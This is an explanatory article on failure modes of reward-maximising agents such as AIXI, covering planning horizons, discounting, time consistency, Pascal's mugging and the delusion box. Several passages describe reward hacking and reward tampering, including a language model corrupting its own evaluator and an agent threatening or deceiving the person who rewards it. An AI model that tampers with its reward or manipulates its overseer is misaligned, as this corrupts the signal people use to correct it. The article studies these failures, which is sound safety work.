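# Pathologies of reinforcement-learning agents: the horizon problem, Pascal's mugging and the delusion box

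## What is a reward-maximising agent, and when is its behaviour a pathology?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. The agent starts with little or no knowledge of its surroundings and has to find out which actions bring more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to fly autonomous helicopters and to play backgammon, Atari video games and Go. Theorists also use the reward-maximising agent as a mathematical model of intelligence in general. They assume it has unlimited computing power and ask what it would do in a world it does not know.

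A reward-maximising agent can behave absurdly even when it follows its formula correctly. The same short formula can lead it to put off every reward forever, give its money to a stranger with a ridiculous story, or ignore the world and feed itself perfect scores. Researchers call these failures the horizon problem, Pascal's mugging and the delusion box.

### The loop and the value formula

At each time step, the agent outputs an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) sends back a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. Hutter (2003) set up the general theory in this form in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He assumes that rewards lie between zero and some fixed maximum, and he expects that humans will eventually supply the rewards and use them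 to dictate what is good. Most textbook methods assume that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the next one. Hutter does not assume this, and his agent may base each action on the entire history.

To choose an action, the agent compares values. The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it takes that action and then continues as well as possible. Write h for the history, a for an action, e for a percept that might follow, r(e) for the reward inside that percept, and w(t) for the weight on rewards that arrive at step t. Then:

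V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [ w(t) × r(e) + V*(hae) ], with the sum over every possible percept e

V*(h) = the largest V(h, a) over all available actions a

To value an action, the agent considers each percept that might come next, adds the percept's weighted reward to the value of the best action after that, and multiplies the result by the percept's probability. The sum of these products over all possible percepts is the action's value. Unrolled over many steps, this is a sum over possible futures of probability times weighted reward. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

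The weights w(t) form the discount function, which determines how far ahead the agent looks. Looking only one step ahead is usually hopeless. Hutter gives the example of a chess-playing agent that is rewarded only when it wins a game. If it maximises only the next reward, nearly every move looks equally good.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a simple example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives, after which the agent receives nothing. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

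- Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. The first step contributes 1/2 (weight) × 1/2 (chance of survival) × 2 (reward) = 1/2, the next contributes 1/8, the next 1/32, and so on.
- Taking action 2 once and action 1 from then on is worth 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

The formula assumes the best continuation, so it assigns 1 to the safe action and 3/4 to the risky one. The agent chooses the safe action at every step, because it faces the same choice again each time it survives.

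### AIXI, the ideal agent

Wyeth and Hutter's agent knows the probabilities P, but an agent in an unknown world needs another way to get them. Hutter's solution is to consider every environment that a computer could simulate. He treats each one as a program q that takes in actions and outputs percepts, and gives it a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. This weighting, called the universal prior, formalises Occam's razor by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

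The agent learns by dropping every program whose output contradicts the history. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose only two remain, a 100-bit program that predicts a reward of 1 and a 110-bit program that predicts 0. The shorter program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the agent puts the probability of getting the reward at 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. Using probabilities computed this way in the value formula gives AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent.

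No computer can run AIXI. Its prior ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of these. Leike (2016) proved a stronger result in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Even a procedure that can revise its answer indefinitely cannot be relied on to settle on AIXI's action, though such procedures do exist for agents that come within any chosen margin of the optimum. Hutter also described a computable variant that does at least as well as any agent with program length l and computing time t per step. Its running time grows as t × 2^l, so even at 100 bits the multiplier exceeds 10^30.

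Nobody can build an incomputable agent such as AIXI, but *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues that such agents are useful for working out the limits of computable ones, because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. If AIXI does something foolish, the cause cannot be slow hardware or a poor learning algorithm. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) adds a more practical reason. "Future AI" is an informal idea, and no safety analysis of it can be rigorous until someone replaces it with a definite algorithm. Both reasons seem sound, but a theorem about AIXI only describes where perfect optimisation leads. Whether any actual machine gets close enough to behave the same way is an empirical question.

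### What counts as a pathology

In this setting, a pathology is behaviour that is optimal under the formula but plainly not what the designer wanted. An agent that reprograms the hardware delivering its reward has no bug, and Ring and Orseau remark that, from its own point of view, it is "just doing its job". Three small changes to Wyeth and Hutter's example show which parts of the formula cause the pathology.

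The value of each action depends on how the agent weights rewards over time. If only the next reward counts, the two actions tie at an expected reward of 1, and the agent has no reason to avoid a coin flip that may end all future rewards. If all rewards count equally for ever, playing safe has infinite value, but so does taking the risk once and playing safe afterwards, so the formula cannot rank them. Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI, and he described an immortal agent that keeps working towards a holiday it never takes.

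If we restore the original weights, cut the chance of surviving action 2 to one in a million, and raise its payoff above 1,999,999, the formula gives action 2 the higher value. The agent then chooses action 2, even though it will almost certainly not survive. This happens because the formula multiplies probability by payoff, however small the probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a puzzle about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens an unimaginable number of lives in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post that followed discussions with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff the year before. Bostrom (2009), in a dialogue also titled *Pascal's Mugging*, credits him with the name. Of the three failures, this is the only one where "plainly" is open to dispute. Yudkowsky asks whether the error might be in his own judgment and not in the formula, though he would sooner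 doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the stranger.

Finally, a third action could overwrite the incoming reward with a 2, at no risk, and do nothing else. Its value is 2, twice that of honest play. The r in the formula is the number the agent receives, and the formula doesn't depend on how that number was produced. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a general version of this action that lets the agent rewrite anything it is about to observe.

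### Bad optimum or failing learner?

Not every disaster for an agent is a pathology in this sense. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action, 0 or 1, sends the agent either to heaven (reward 1 for ever) or to hell (reward 0 for ever). The environments differ only in which action leads where. An agent that does not know which one it is in must guess, and either guess is ruinous in one of them. The optimal action in each environment is sensible, and an agent that misses it does so for lack of information. Hutter comments that one should not blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision of this kind.

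One way to tell the cases apart is to replace the agent's prior with the truth and see whether the odd behaviour goes away. Ring and Orseau define, for each of their agents, a non-learning twin that knows its environment exactly. In the heaven and hell example, the twin chooses heaven. The delusion box is different because the agent has more reason to use the box as it becomes surer that the box is there. Hutter's immortal agent also fails with full knowledge of its environment.

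The mugging is harder to classify by this test. An agent that knew the stranger was lying would keep its money, so in one sense the fault is ignorance. But the agent has learned correctly, since its prior and its history do imply a minute probability that the threat is real. When that chance is a true feature of the world, as in the one-in-a-million version of the example, even an agent that knew everything would pay. It seems right to count the mugging as a failure of the optimum, provided "optimum" means the best action by the agent's own beliefs.

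Leike's results show why those beliefs need care. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so there are many universal priors, and he showed that an unlucky or malicious choice among them makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Hutter had proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that every policy has this property once the class includes all computable environments. So when AIXI does something stupid in an example, the cause may only be a bad prior. The horizon problem and the delusion box do not depend on a bad prior, because they occur even when the agent knows the truth.

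### Reward and utility

An agent might maximise something other than reward. A utility function is a rule that scores whole histories or states of the world, and the sum of the rewards in a history is one example. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. Hutter originally defined AIXI only for agents that maximise an external reward. Wyeth and Hutter are less sure that reward is enough, and they extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because a goal that the user can specify may be useful for alignment.

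Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, gives the example of Bob, who rewards an agent by pushing a button. A clever enough agent may threaten Bob, deceive him, or get somebody else to take his place. A utility function could in principle score the things Bob cares about instead of the button presses. But someone has to write it down in advance, and Heinisch considers this strictly harder than supplying rewards, because any reward scheme can be rewritten as a utility function. A utility function over histories also still scores a record of percepts, so an agent that can falsify its percepts can falsify that record.

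The choice also affects Pascal's mugging. With Hutter's capped rewards and weights that have a finite sum, value is bounded and no promise can exceed the bound, whereas a utility function can be unbounded. Heinisch's essay is one of the few that cover all three problems together. She calls the finite horizon a very problematic assumption, notes that expected utility can diverge when utility is unbounded and the set of possible percepts is infinite, and then discusses the delusion box.

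### Tampering and hacking

An agent can collect unintended reward in two quite different ways. One is reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly through a flaw in the specification while the reward process itself stays intact. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that driving in circles is optimal. Its sensors work and its reward program runs as written, but the designer specified the wrong reward.

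Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. An older word for reward tampering is "wireheading", and the paper cites a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

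The two problems need different repairs. A better reward function would stop the robot from circling, but it would not fix the Super Mario bug, because an agent that can overwrite its score can do so whatever reward function produced it. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, and ask how to keep an agent from tampering with an otherwise well-designed reward process.

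Researchers use "reward hacking" and "reward tampering" inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues use "reward hacking" for unintended reward obtained for any reason. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) defines hacking more narrowly, as exploiting loopholes in the reward function (with long-winded or flattering answers, for example), and tampering as manipulating the rewarding process. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a language model with write access to its own evaluator, which it can corrupt so that every solution scores highly, and calls this reward hacking. By the definitions above it is tampering, so anyone comparing published rates of "reward hacking" has to check what the model altered.

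## Why does every choice of planning horizon cause trouble?

The weights w(t) in the value formula determine how much a distant reward counts, and someone has to choose them. If they decrease too fast, the agent incurs losses it could have foreseen. If they never decrease, the agent may put off collecting its reward forever. Any choice in between depends on a number that is hard to justify.

### Stopping the search at a fixed depth

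Chess programmers were the first to encounter the problem of a short horizon. A typical program of the early 1970s searched about five plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), then scored each final position with a fixed rule that mostly counted pieces. Anything the rule could not detect in those positions had no influence on the choice of move. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) called the errors caused by this cutoff the "horizon effect".

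*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves deep. If the bishop retreats, Black traps it by advancing a pawn, so the program counts the bishop as lost and searches for a better move. It finds a pawn push that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three half-moves. Black's trapping move would now come fourth, so the program scores the position as if the bishop were safe. It gives up the pawn and faces the same threat on its next turn. It would then probably give up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, until a winning position became hopeless.

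The classic remedy is quiescence search, which continues the search until the position is quiet. A program that stops just after its queen has taken a defended rook counts the rook as a gain and misses the recapture of the queen. Playing out all the captures before counting material avoids this mistake. The program in the bishop example already has a quiescence search, but it doesn't save the bishop because it looks only at captures, and the move that traps the bishop captures nothing. The programmer Greenblatt had his program follow its preferred line for two more half-moves before accepting it. This exposes a threat one move away but not one that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon back could not cure the problem.

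Berliner also described the opposite error, in which the program takes a gain too early. In one endgame, White can force the promotion of a pawn to a queen by first making two quiet bishop moves. A three-half-move search is too short to find the full benefit, so the program pushes the pawn at once and wins only a knight. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules in both stages of the search and regularly looked ten half-moves ahead. It solved tactical puzzles well but did not play a good full game.

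### Discounting the future gradually

An agent with a search limit counts rewards before the cut-off in full and ignores any after it. Geometric discounting instead reduces the weight of rewards gradually, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ (gamma, the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This equals the total from 1/(1−γ) steps of undiscounted reward, so researchers usually quote 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon.

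Leike instead defines the horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the number of steps that contain half the weight, which is 69 for the same γ. Once ε is fixed, the measures differ by a constant factor, and all of them grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

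The consequences are easy to calculate. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 229 steps is worth 10 × 0.99^229 ≈ 1.001 now. After 230 steps it is worth 0.991, so the agent would rather have a reward of 1 immediately. The same calculation for other values of γ gives:

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold half the weight | Delay at which 10 later is worth less than 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 45 |
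| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 1,386 | 4,605 |

An agent that discounts future rewards also makes a milder version of the chess program's mistake. With γ = 0.99, postponing a loss of 10 by 100 steps reduces its discounted size from 10 to 3.66. The agent will therefore give up as much as 6.34 in immediate reward to delay the loss, even though it still happens in full.

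Sometimes γ has a natural value. If an agent has a 99% chance of surviving each step, then 0.99^k is the chance that it will survive to receive a reward k steps away, and the discounted sum is its expected reward. Hutter accepts this case but objects that in all others, discounting replaces an arbitrary lifetime with an equally arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). He writes that "Every damping introduces a time scale", and some task will always need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Weights such as 1/k² avoid fixing the scale in advance by letting the horizon grow with the agent's age, but the designer still decides how fast it grows.

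A fixed γ can also stop an agent from learning. Hutter cites results showing that for any γ below 1, an agent choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates can settle permanently on an inferior one, even if it makes the best possible use of its evidence. Testing the other machines means giving up reward now, and the benefit of finding a better one comes too late to count for much.

Raising γ also doesn't steadily improve an agent's plans. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small environment with a fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large γ, and the right branch is best in between. The same pattern appears if the left branch pays 1 immediately and 3 after three steps, and the right branch pays 3 after one step. At γ = 0.2 the left branch has the higher discounted return, 1.02 against 0.6. At γ = 0.6 the right branch is better,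 with 1.8 against 1.65, and at γ = 0.9 the left branch is better again, with 3.19 against 2.7. So even if the agent's behaviour stops changing over the few values of γ a designer tries, it may change again at the next one.

### Having no limit at all

If every finite horizon is arbitrary, one alternative is to have no horizon. Hutter gives an example of the trouble this can cause under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". His agent lives in a world where s consecutive days of work earn s² days of holiday. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of earned holiday.

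Suppose first that the agent lives for 110 days and knows it. Its best plan is to work for 10 days and take the remaining 100 as holiday, for a total reward of 100. If it works for 11 days, it earns 121 days of holiday but has only 99 left to take them in. If it works for 9, takes 81 off, works for another 4 and takes 16 off, its reward is 97. If it alternates two days of work with four days of holiday, its reward is only 72. In general, the agent should work for s days, where s + s² equals its lifetime in days, and take the rest as holiday.

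A longer life makes this plan look even better. An agent with 10,100 days works for 100 of them and collects 10,000. An agent with 1,001,000 days works for 1,000 and collects a million. The share of life spent working falls from 9% to 1% to 0.1%, but the start of the holiday moves from day 11 to day 101 to day 1,001. However late the date, every agent with a long enough life is still working on it. An agent with an infinite lifetime that follows this pattern works every day and collects 0, the worst possible result.

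As the lifetime grows, the plans' average reward per day climbs towards 1, but the plans converge to one that is terrible for an infinite life. Hutter expects AIXI to work for ever too, once it has discovered the rule. A huge finite lifetime does little to solve the problem. Hutter suggests 2^65,536 steps as an example of a large but simple horizon. In the holiday world, an agent with that lifetime would work for about 2^32,768 steps before its first day off, which is longer than anyone would be around to observe.

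How much this matters depends on how common such worlds are. The holiday world is unusual because a reward today can depend on an unbroken run of work arbitrarily long ago. Hutter conjectured that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in environments without such long-range dependence, but he did not prove it. He was also unsure whether the choice of horizon is a minor detail or a central problem for any system that plans.

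### Why there may be no best plan

Wyeth and Hutter isolate the cause with an even simpler example, in which an agent can either wait or act. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and after that it receives nothing. They apply no discount. The reward is 0.5 for acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Whatever step the agent picks, the next one is better, yet an agent that always waits gets 0. No plan is optimal, so the agent can't follow an instruction to choose the best one.

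Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The utility function in the example is not continuous. A history in which the agent waits forever has utility 0, but one in which it waits for 999,999 steps and then acts has utility 0.999999, even though the two histories agree for the first 999,999 steps.

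We can show that continuity guarantees a best plan by starting with a list of plans whose values come closer and closer to the highest value that any plan can approach. The agent has only finitely many possible first actions, so at least one of them begins infinitely many plans on the list. We choose such an action and keep only the plans that begin with it. Only finitely many percepts can follow, so the same sorting works for the second action, then the third, and so on. The chosen actions make up a new plan, which agrees with better and better plans on the list for longer and longer stretches. If utility is continuous, the value of the new plan must equal the limit of theirs, so it is optimal. In the example, the same sorting produces the plan that always waits, which is worth nothing even though it agrees with excellent plans for arbitrarily long stretches.

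A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous, because the rewards after the first n steps can change it by at most γ^n/(1−γ). Discounting therefore gives the waiting agent a best time to act, but that time depends on γ, and nothing about the task favours one value of γ over another. With γ = 0.99 the agent should act at step 10 (step 11 is exactly as good), and with γ = 0.999 at step 32.

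Other continuous utility functions have the same problem. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, continuity implies that for any margin, however small, there is some number of steps after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. That number is an effective horizon. Wyeth and Hutter's condition allows many goals besides discounted reward, but it still requires the agent to be nearly indifferent to events far enough in the future.

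### Averaging instead of adding

Another way to avoid infinite totals is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless future. This rules out working for ever in the holiday world, because that averages 0. An agent there could instead work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on, and its average would approach the maximum of 1.

An infinite average ignores any finite stretch of behaviour. An agent that earns nothing for its first million steps and then 1 at every step has an average of 0.999 after a billion steps. In the limit its average is 1, the same as that of an agent that wasted no steps. Hutter makes this point generally for simple environments, where an agent can do anything at all for any finite number of steps and still match the best possible average if it behaves optimally afterwards. A designer who runs the machine for ten years therefore has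 no assurance that it will do anything useful in that time.

The average may also fail to exist. Suppose the rewards come as one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The running average then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A standard way to break ties is to compare how much total reward each policy gains relative to the long-run average. This works in well-behaved environments where the agent can always get back to where it was, but elsewhere this quantity may also never settle. Hutter warns that the policy reached by moving γ closer and closer to 1 can also perform very badly, so the designer has to fix some γ below 1 in advance, but he leaves open how to choose it.

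### How engineers set the horizon

In practice, designers mostly choose γ to suit the learning algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives two mathematical reasons for keeping it below 1. The total reward stays finite, and the standard update rule becomes a contraction, so each full update reduces the largest error in the agent's value estimates to at most γ times its previous size. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with neural networks, a lower γ also generally makes training much more stable, even when the designer wants to maximize the undiscounted total. The agent then trains on a different objective because the intended one is too hard to learn.

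Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, measured both sides of this trade-off on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes a successful human player between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. They trained a standard learning algorithm, PPO, for 8 billion steps at several values of γ and rewarded it for uncovering new parts of the map. Performance rose steadily up to γ = 0.9995 and collapsed above it. The likely reason is that a sum over thousands of uncertain future rewards varies so much between attempts that the agent can no longer tell which actions helped. An effective horizon of 2,000 steps therefore worked best in a game that may last fifty times as long. (The comparison is rough, because one step by the agent can cover many turns.)

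Matthews and colleagues also tested a two-level agent, in which a controller sets goals for a lower-level policy. This agent beat PPO's best result even with the controller's γ close to 0.99, and changing that γ made little difference. They attribute the gain to better exploration, whereas people often recommend such designs for long tasks in the belief that the controller can plan over longer periods. Performance on long tasks can evidently improve without a longer planning horizon, so success on such a task is weak evidence that an agent plans far ahead.

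Results from other settings fit the same pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm's settings while it ran. A larger γ eased the planning problem but made learning less stable. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) studied agents that learn which states tend to follow which, with γ controlling how far into the future the training examples reach. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 did not fix the baseline method's poor performance on long tasks, possibly because near and distant goals became harder to tell apart. Another method that kept γ at 0.99 and planned through intermediate waypoints did much better.

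Some researchers have stopped looking for a single discount factor, γ. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) trains several value estimates, each with its own γ, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the state. It did best on tasks with delayed rewards and was competitive on others. *AdaGamma* (2026) makes the discount factor depend on the state. Both approaches are more flexible, but a designer still has to supply the set of discount factors or a rule for learning them.

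Language models are the main exception. The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds that nearly all training frameworks for them set γ = 1. A response or a task attempt eventually ends, so the total reward is finite even without discounting, and often the only reward is a score at the end. With γ = 0.99 per token, the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer would be discounted at the first token to less than a twenty-thousandth of its value, so training would strongly favour short answers.

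Whether that helps depends on the task. *GEM* (2025) trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower values of γ led it to use fewer guesses and so moved it towards binary search, the best strategy. In *ProCredit*, however, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that models of all three sizes did better without discounting on AppWorld, a set of tasks that can require dozens of operations across several apps. Discounting at 0.95 per turn, which gives success 40 turns away 13% of its full weight, shortened attempts and led to failures on the hard tasks. With the largest model, a competing method that used the same progress rewards with γ = 0.95 completed 57% of the standard test tasks, against 75% for a basic method that rewarded only final success. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount factor. *Empowering Multi-Turn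 Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does discount from turn to turn, and reports that choosing the right γ is crucial. Some safety proposals deliberately shorten the horizon to give an agent less reason to tamper with its reward.

These systems still have a horizon when γ = 1. Ma and colleagues can leave out the discount because each attempt has a maximum number of turns, just as Hutter's agent takes its holiday because it has only 110 days to live. According to *GEM*, when earlier projects used a training method that could not include a discount, they tuned this maximum to make their agents efficient. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and the agent cannot earn the reward for finishing a task that needs even one more turn than the limit allows.

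## Which discounting rules keep an agent to its own plans?

An agent with a reasonable horizon can still fail because the horizon moves along with it. Suppose a prize is worth 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2, and so on, and the agent can take it only once. The agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next four. At step 1, its best plan is to take the prize at step 5. At step 2, its horizon reaches step 6, so it plans to wait until then. By step 100, it plans to take the prize at step 104 and has collected nothing.

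This agent has a best plan at every step but never carries one out. This fault is called time inconsistency, which means making a plan that one will predictably abandon later without having learned anything new. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that considers only the current step and the next, with the same rising rewards as in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example (1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4). It also waits forever, whereas an agent that discounts geometrically takes the prize when it first planned to.

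Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth also have a sliding window. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble of this kind is rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards that grow in this way.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

Gradual discounting can cause the same problem as the sharp cutoff of a sliding window. Economists often model human impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides a reward by one plus its delay. Suppose an agent must choose between a prize of 10 at time 10 and a prize of 15 at time 13. At time 0 the larger prize is worth 15/14 ≈ 1.07 and the smaller one 10/11 ≈ 0.91, so the agent plans to wait for the larger. The two are equal in value at time 5, and after that the smaller prize is worth more. At time 10 the smaller prize is worth 10 and the larger one 15/4 = 3.75, so the agent abandons its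 plan and takes the smaller prize.

Many people choose similarly. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Geometric discounting cannot produce this reversal. In the earlier example, the larger prize is always worth 1.5 × γ³ times the smaller one, however far away both are. An agent with γ above about 0.874 therefore always waits for the larger prize, while one with a lower γ always takes the smaller.

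### When weights are consistent

Write w(t) for the weight an agent originally puts on a reward at time t, and w_k(t) for the weight it puts on the same reward once it has reached time k. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k × w(t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the later weights must be a rescaling of the original ones. One direction of the proof is easy, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number and leaves the plans in the same order.

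Conversely, if the later weights are not a rescaling of the earlier ones, then the relative weight of some two future dates has changed. In the hyperbolic example, time 13 has 11/14 ≈ 0.79 of the weight of time 10 when the agent is at time 0, but only 0.25 when it is at time 10. Suppose the agent can choose between a prize at time 13 and a smaller one at time 10. If the smaller prize is between 0.25 and 0.79 times the size of the larger, the agent plans at time 0 to take the larger prize but switches to the smaller one at time 10. The prizes above produce this switch because their ratio is 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

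If the weights depend only on the delay, the theorem requires each extra step of delay to multiply the weight by the same factor, which is geometric discounting. The economist Robert Strotz had already shown this for continuous time in the 1950s. If the weights instead depend on the date, a designer can choose any list of weights, one for each future date, and the agent will be consistent as long as it never resets the list.

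This applies even to hyperbolic weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends the survival interpretation of γ to other discount functions. Suppose the agent's chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t), because it doesn't know how dangerous its world is. Once it has survived to time 10, it has an 11/14 chance of surviving to time 13, so the prize of 15 is worth 11.8 and the agent waits for it as planned. The reversal happens only if the agent treats each moment as time 0 and ignores what its survival so far implies about the danger.

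Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, tested the difference on 50 Atari games. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues restarted the hyperbolic weights at every step. Moghimi and colleagues fixed the weights from the start of each game and let the policy depend on the time. Their agent did better in 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.9% and a median gain of 18.1%. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that could observe the time. Some of this gain may come from looking further ahead for most of the game, because fixed hyperbolic weights discount less from one step to the next as the game goes on.

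Small departures from consistency cause limited losses. Lattimore and Hutter showed that the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, plus an arbitrarily small remainder. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, as is cutting off a geometric agent's search after N steps if N is large enough. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss could reach 23 out of a maximum of 63 when N = 100, but it is below 0.005 when N = 1,000.

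### An agent that expects to change its mind

Some agents cannot choose their discount weights but know how the weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter compare such an agent to a recovering alcoholic who pours his drink away in the morning because he knows he will want it that evening. They treat the agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by its own weights.

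In one of their examples, the first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take 1 and pass the choice on. The second player can then take 3 immediately, or take 1 followed by 3. The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the possible outcomes are worth:

- 2×4 = 8 for taking the 4;
- 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 if the second player takes 3 immediately;
- 2×1 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 9 if the second player waits.

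The first player would like to pass and have the second player wait. But the second player gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1, so it prefers a reward of 3 now (worth 9) to 1 now and 3 at the next step (worth 6). The first player foresees this and takes the 4.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a plan that no single player wants to depart from at any point in the game. Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one always exists in their setting, but there may be several. In their growing-prize example with the two-step window, a player should wait if it expects the next player to take the prize, and take the prize if it expects the next player to wait. So there are two equilibria, one in which the odd-numbered players would take the prize and one in which the even-numbered players would. The first player can choose the second equilibrium by waiting, and the agent then gets 2/3 at step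 2, which is far better than nothing. Still, Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to use consistent weights.

Finding an equilibrium can be difficult. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) cites an example with finitely many states that has no equilibrium unless the policy randomises. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows policies that depend on the whole history, so the example is compatible with it if the example's policies can depend only on the current state. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) reaches an equilibrium in continuous time by repeatedly improving a randomised policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited for agents that must also learn their environment.

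### A horizon that grows with age

The table below compares the main discounting rules. In the hyperbolic rule, κ controls how steeply the weights fall. In the last row, K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number t.

| Rule | Weight at time k on a reward at time t | Consistent? | How far ahead the agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 1 if t − k < h, otherwise 0 | No | Always h steps |
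| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes | Up to a fixed end date |
| Geometric | γ^t | Yes | The same distance at every age |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No | No finite limit, as the weights have an infinite sum |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | Yes | In proportion to its age |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | Yes | Eventually further than any computable function of its age |

Power discounting makes an agent more patient as it gets older. With the closely related weights 1/(t(t+1)), the total weight from step t onwards is 1/t, so half of it falls from step 2t onwards. An agent at step 100 has half its remaining weight in the next 100 steps, and one at step 1,000 has half in the next 1,000. Hutter likes this rule partly because people also seem to plan ahead for about as many years as they have lived.

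This agent becomes more patient with age but sticks to its plans. Offered 10 at step 10 or 15 at step 13, it values them at 10/110 ≈ 0.091 and 15/182 ≈ 0.082 and takes the smaller prize. If the same prizes come at steps 100 and 103, it waits for the larger one. It would have made both choices at step 1 and still agrees with them when the time comes, though an observer who recorded only the delays might think it had changed its mind.

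Hutter prefers the universal discount because it gives the longest horizon of any discount that keeps the total reward finite and that a computer can approximate from below. A designer can still make the agent greedier by making later rewards smaller. But K(t) is not computable, and the weights are strange. The number 1,000,000 has a shorter program than most numbers near it, so the agent cares more about a reward at step 1,000,000 than about the same reward a few steps earlier. The theory of AIXI does not settle which discount to use, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a specified horizon or discounting scheme among its core assumptions.

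### Simulated procrastination

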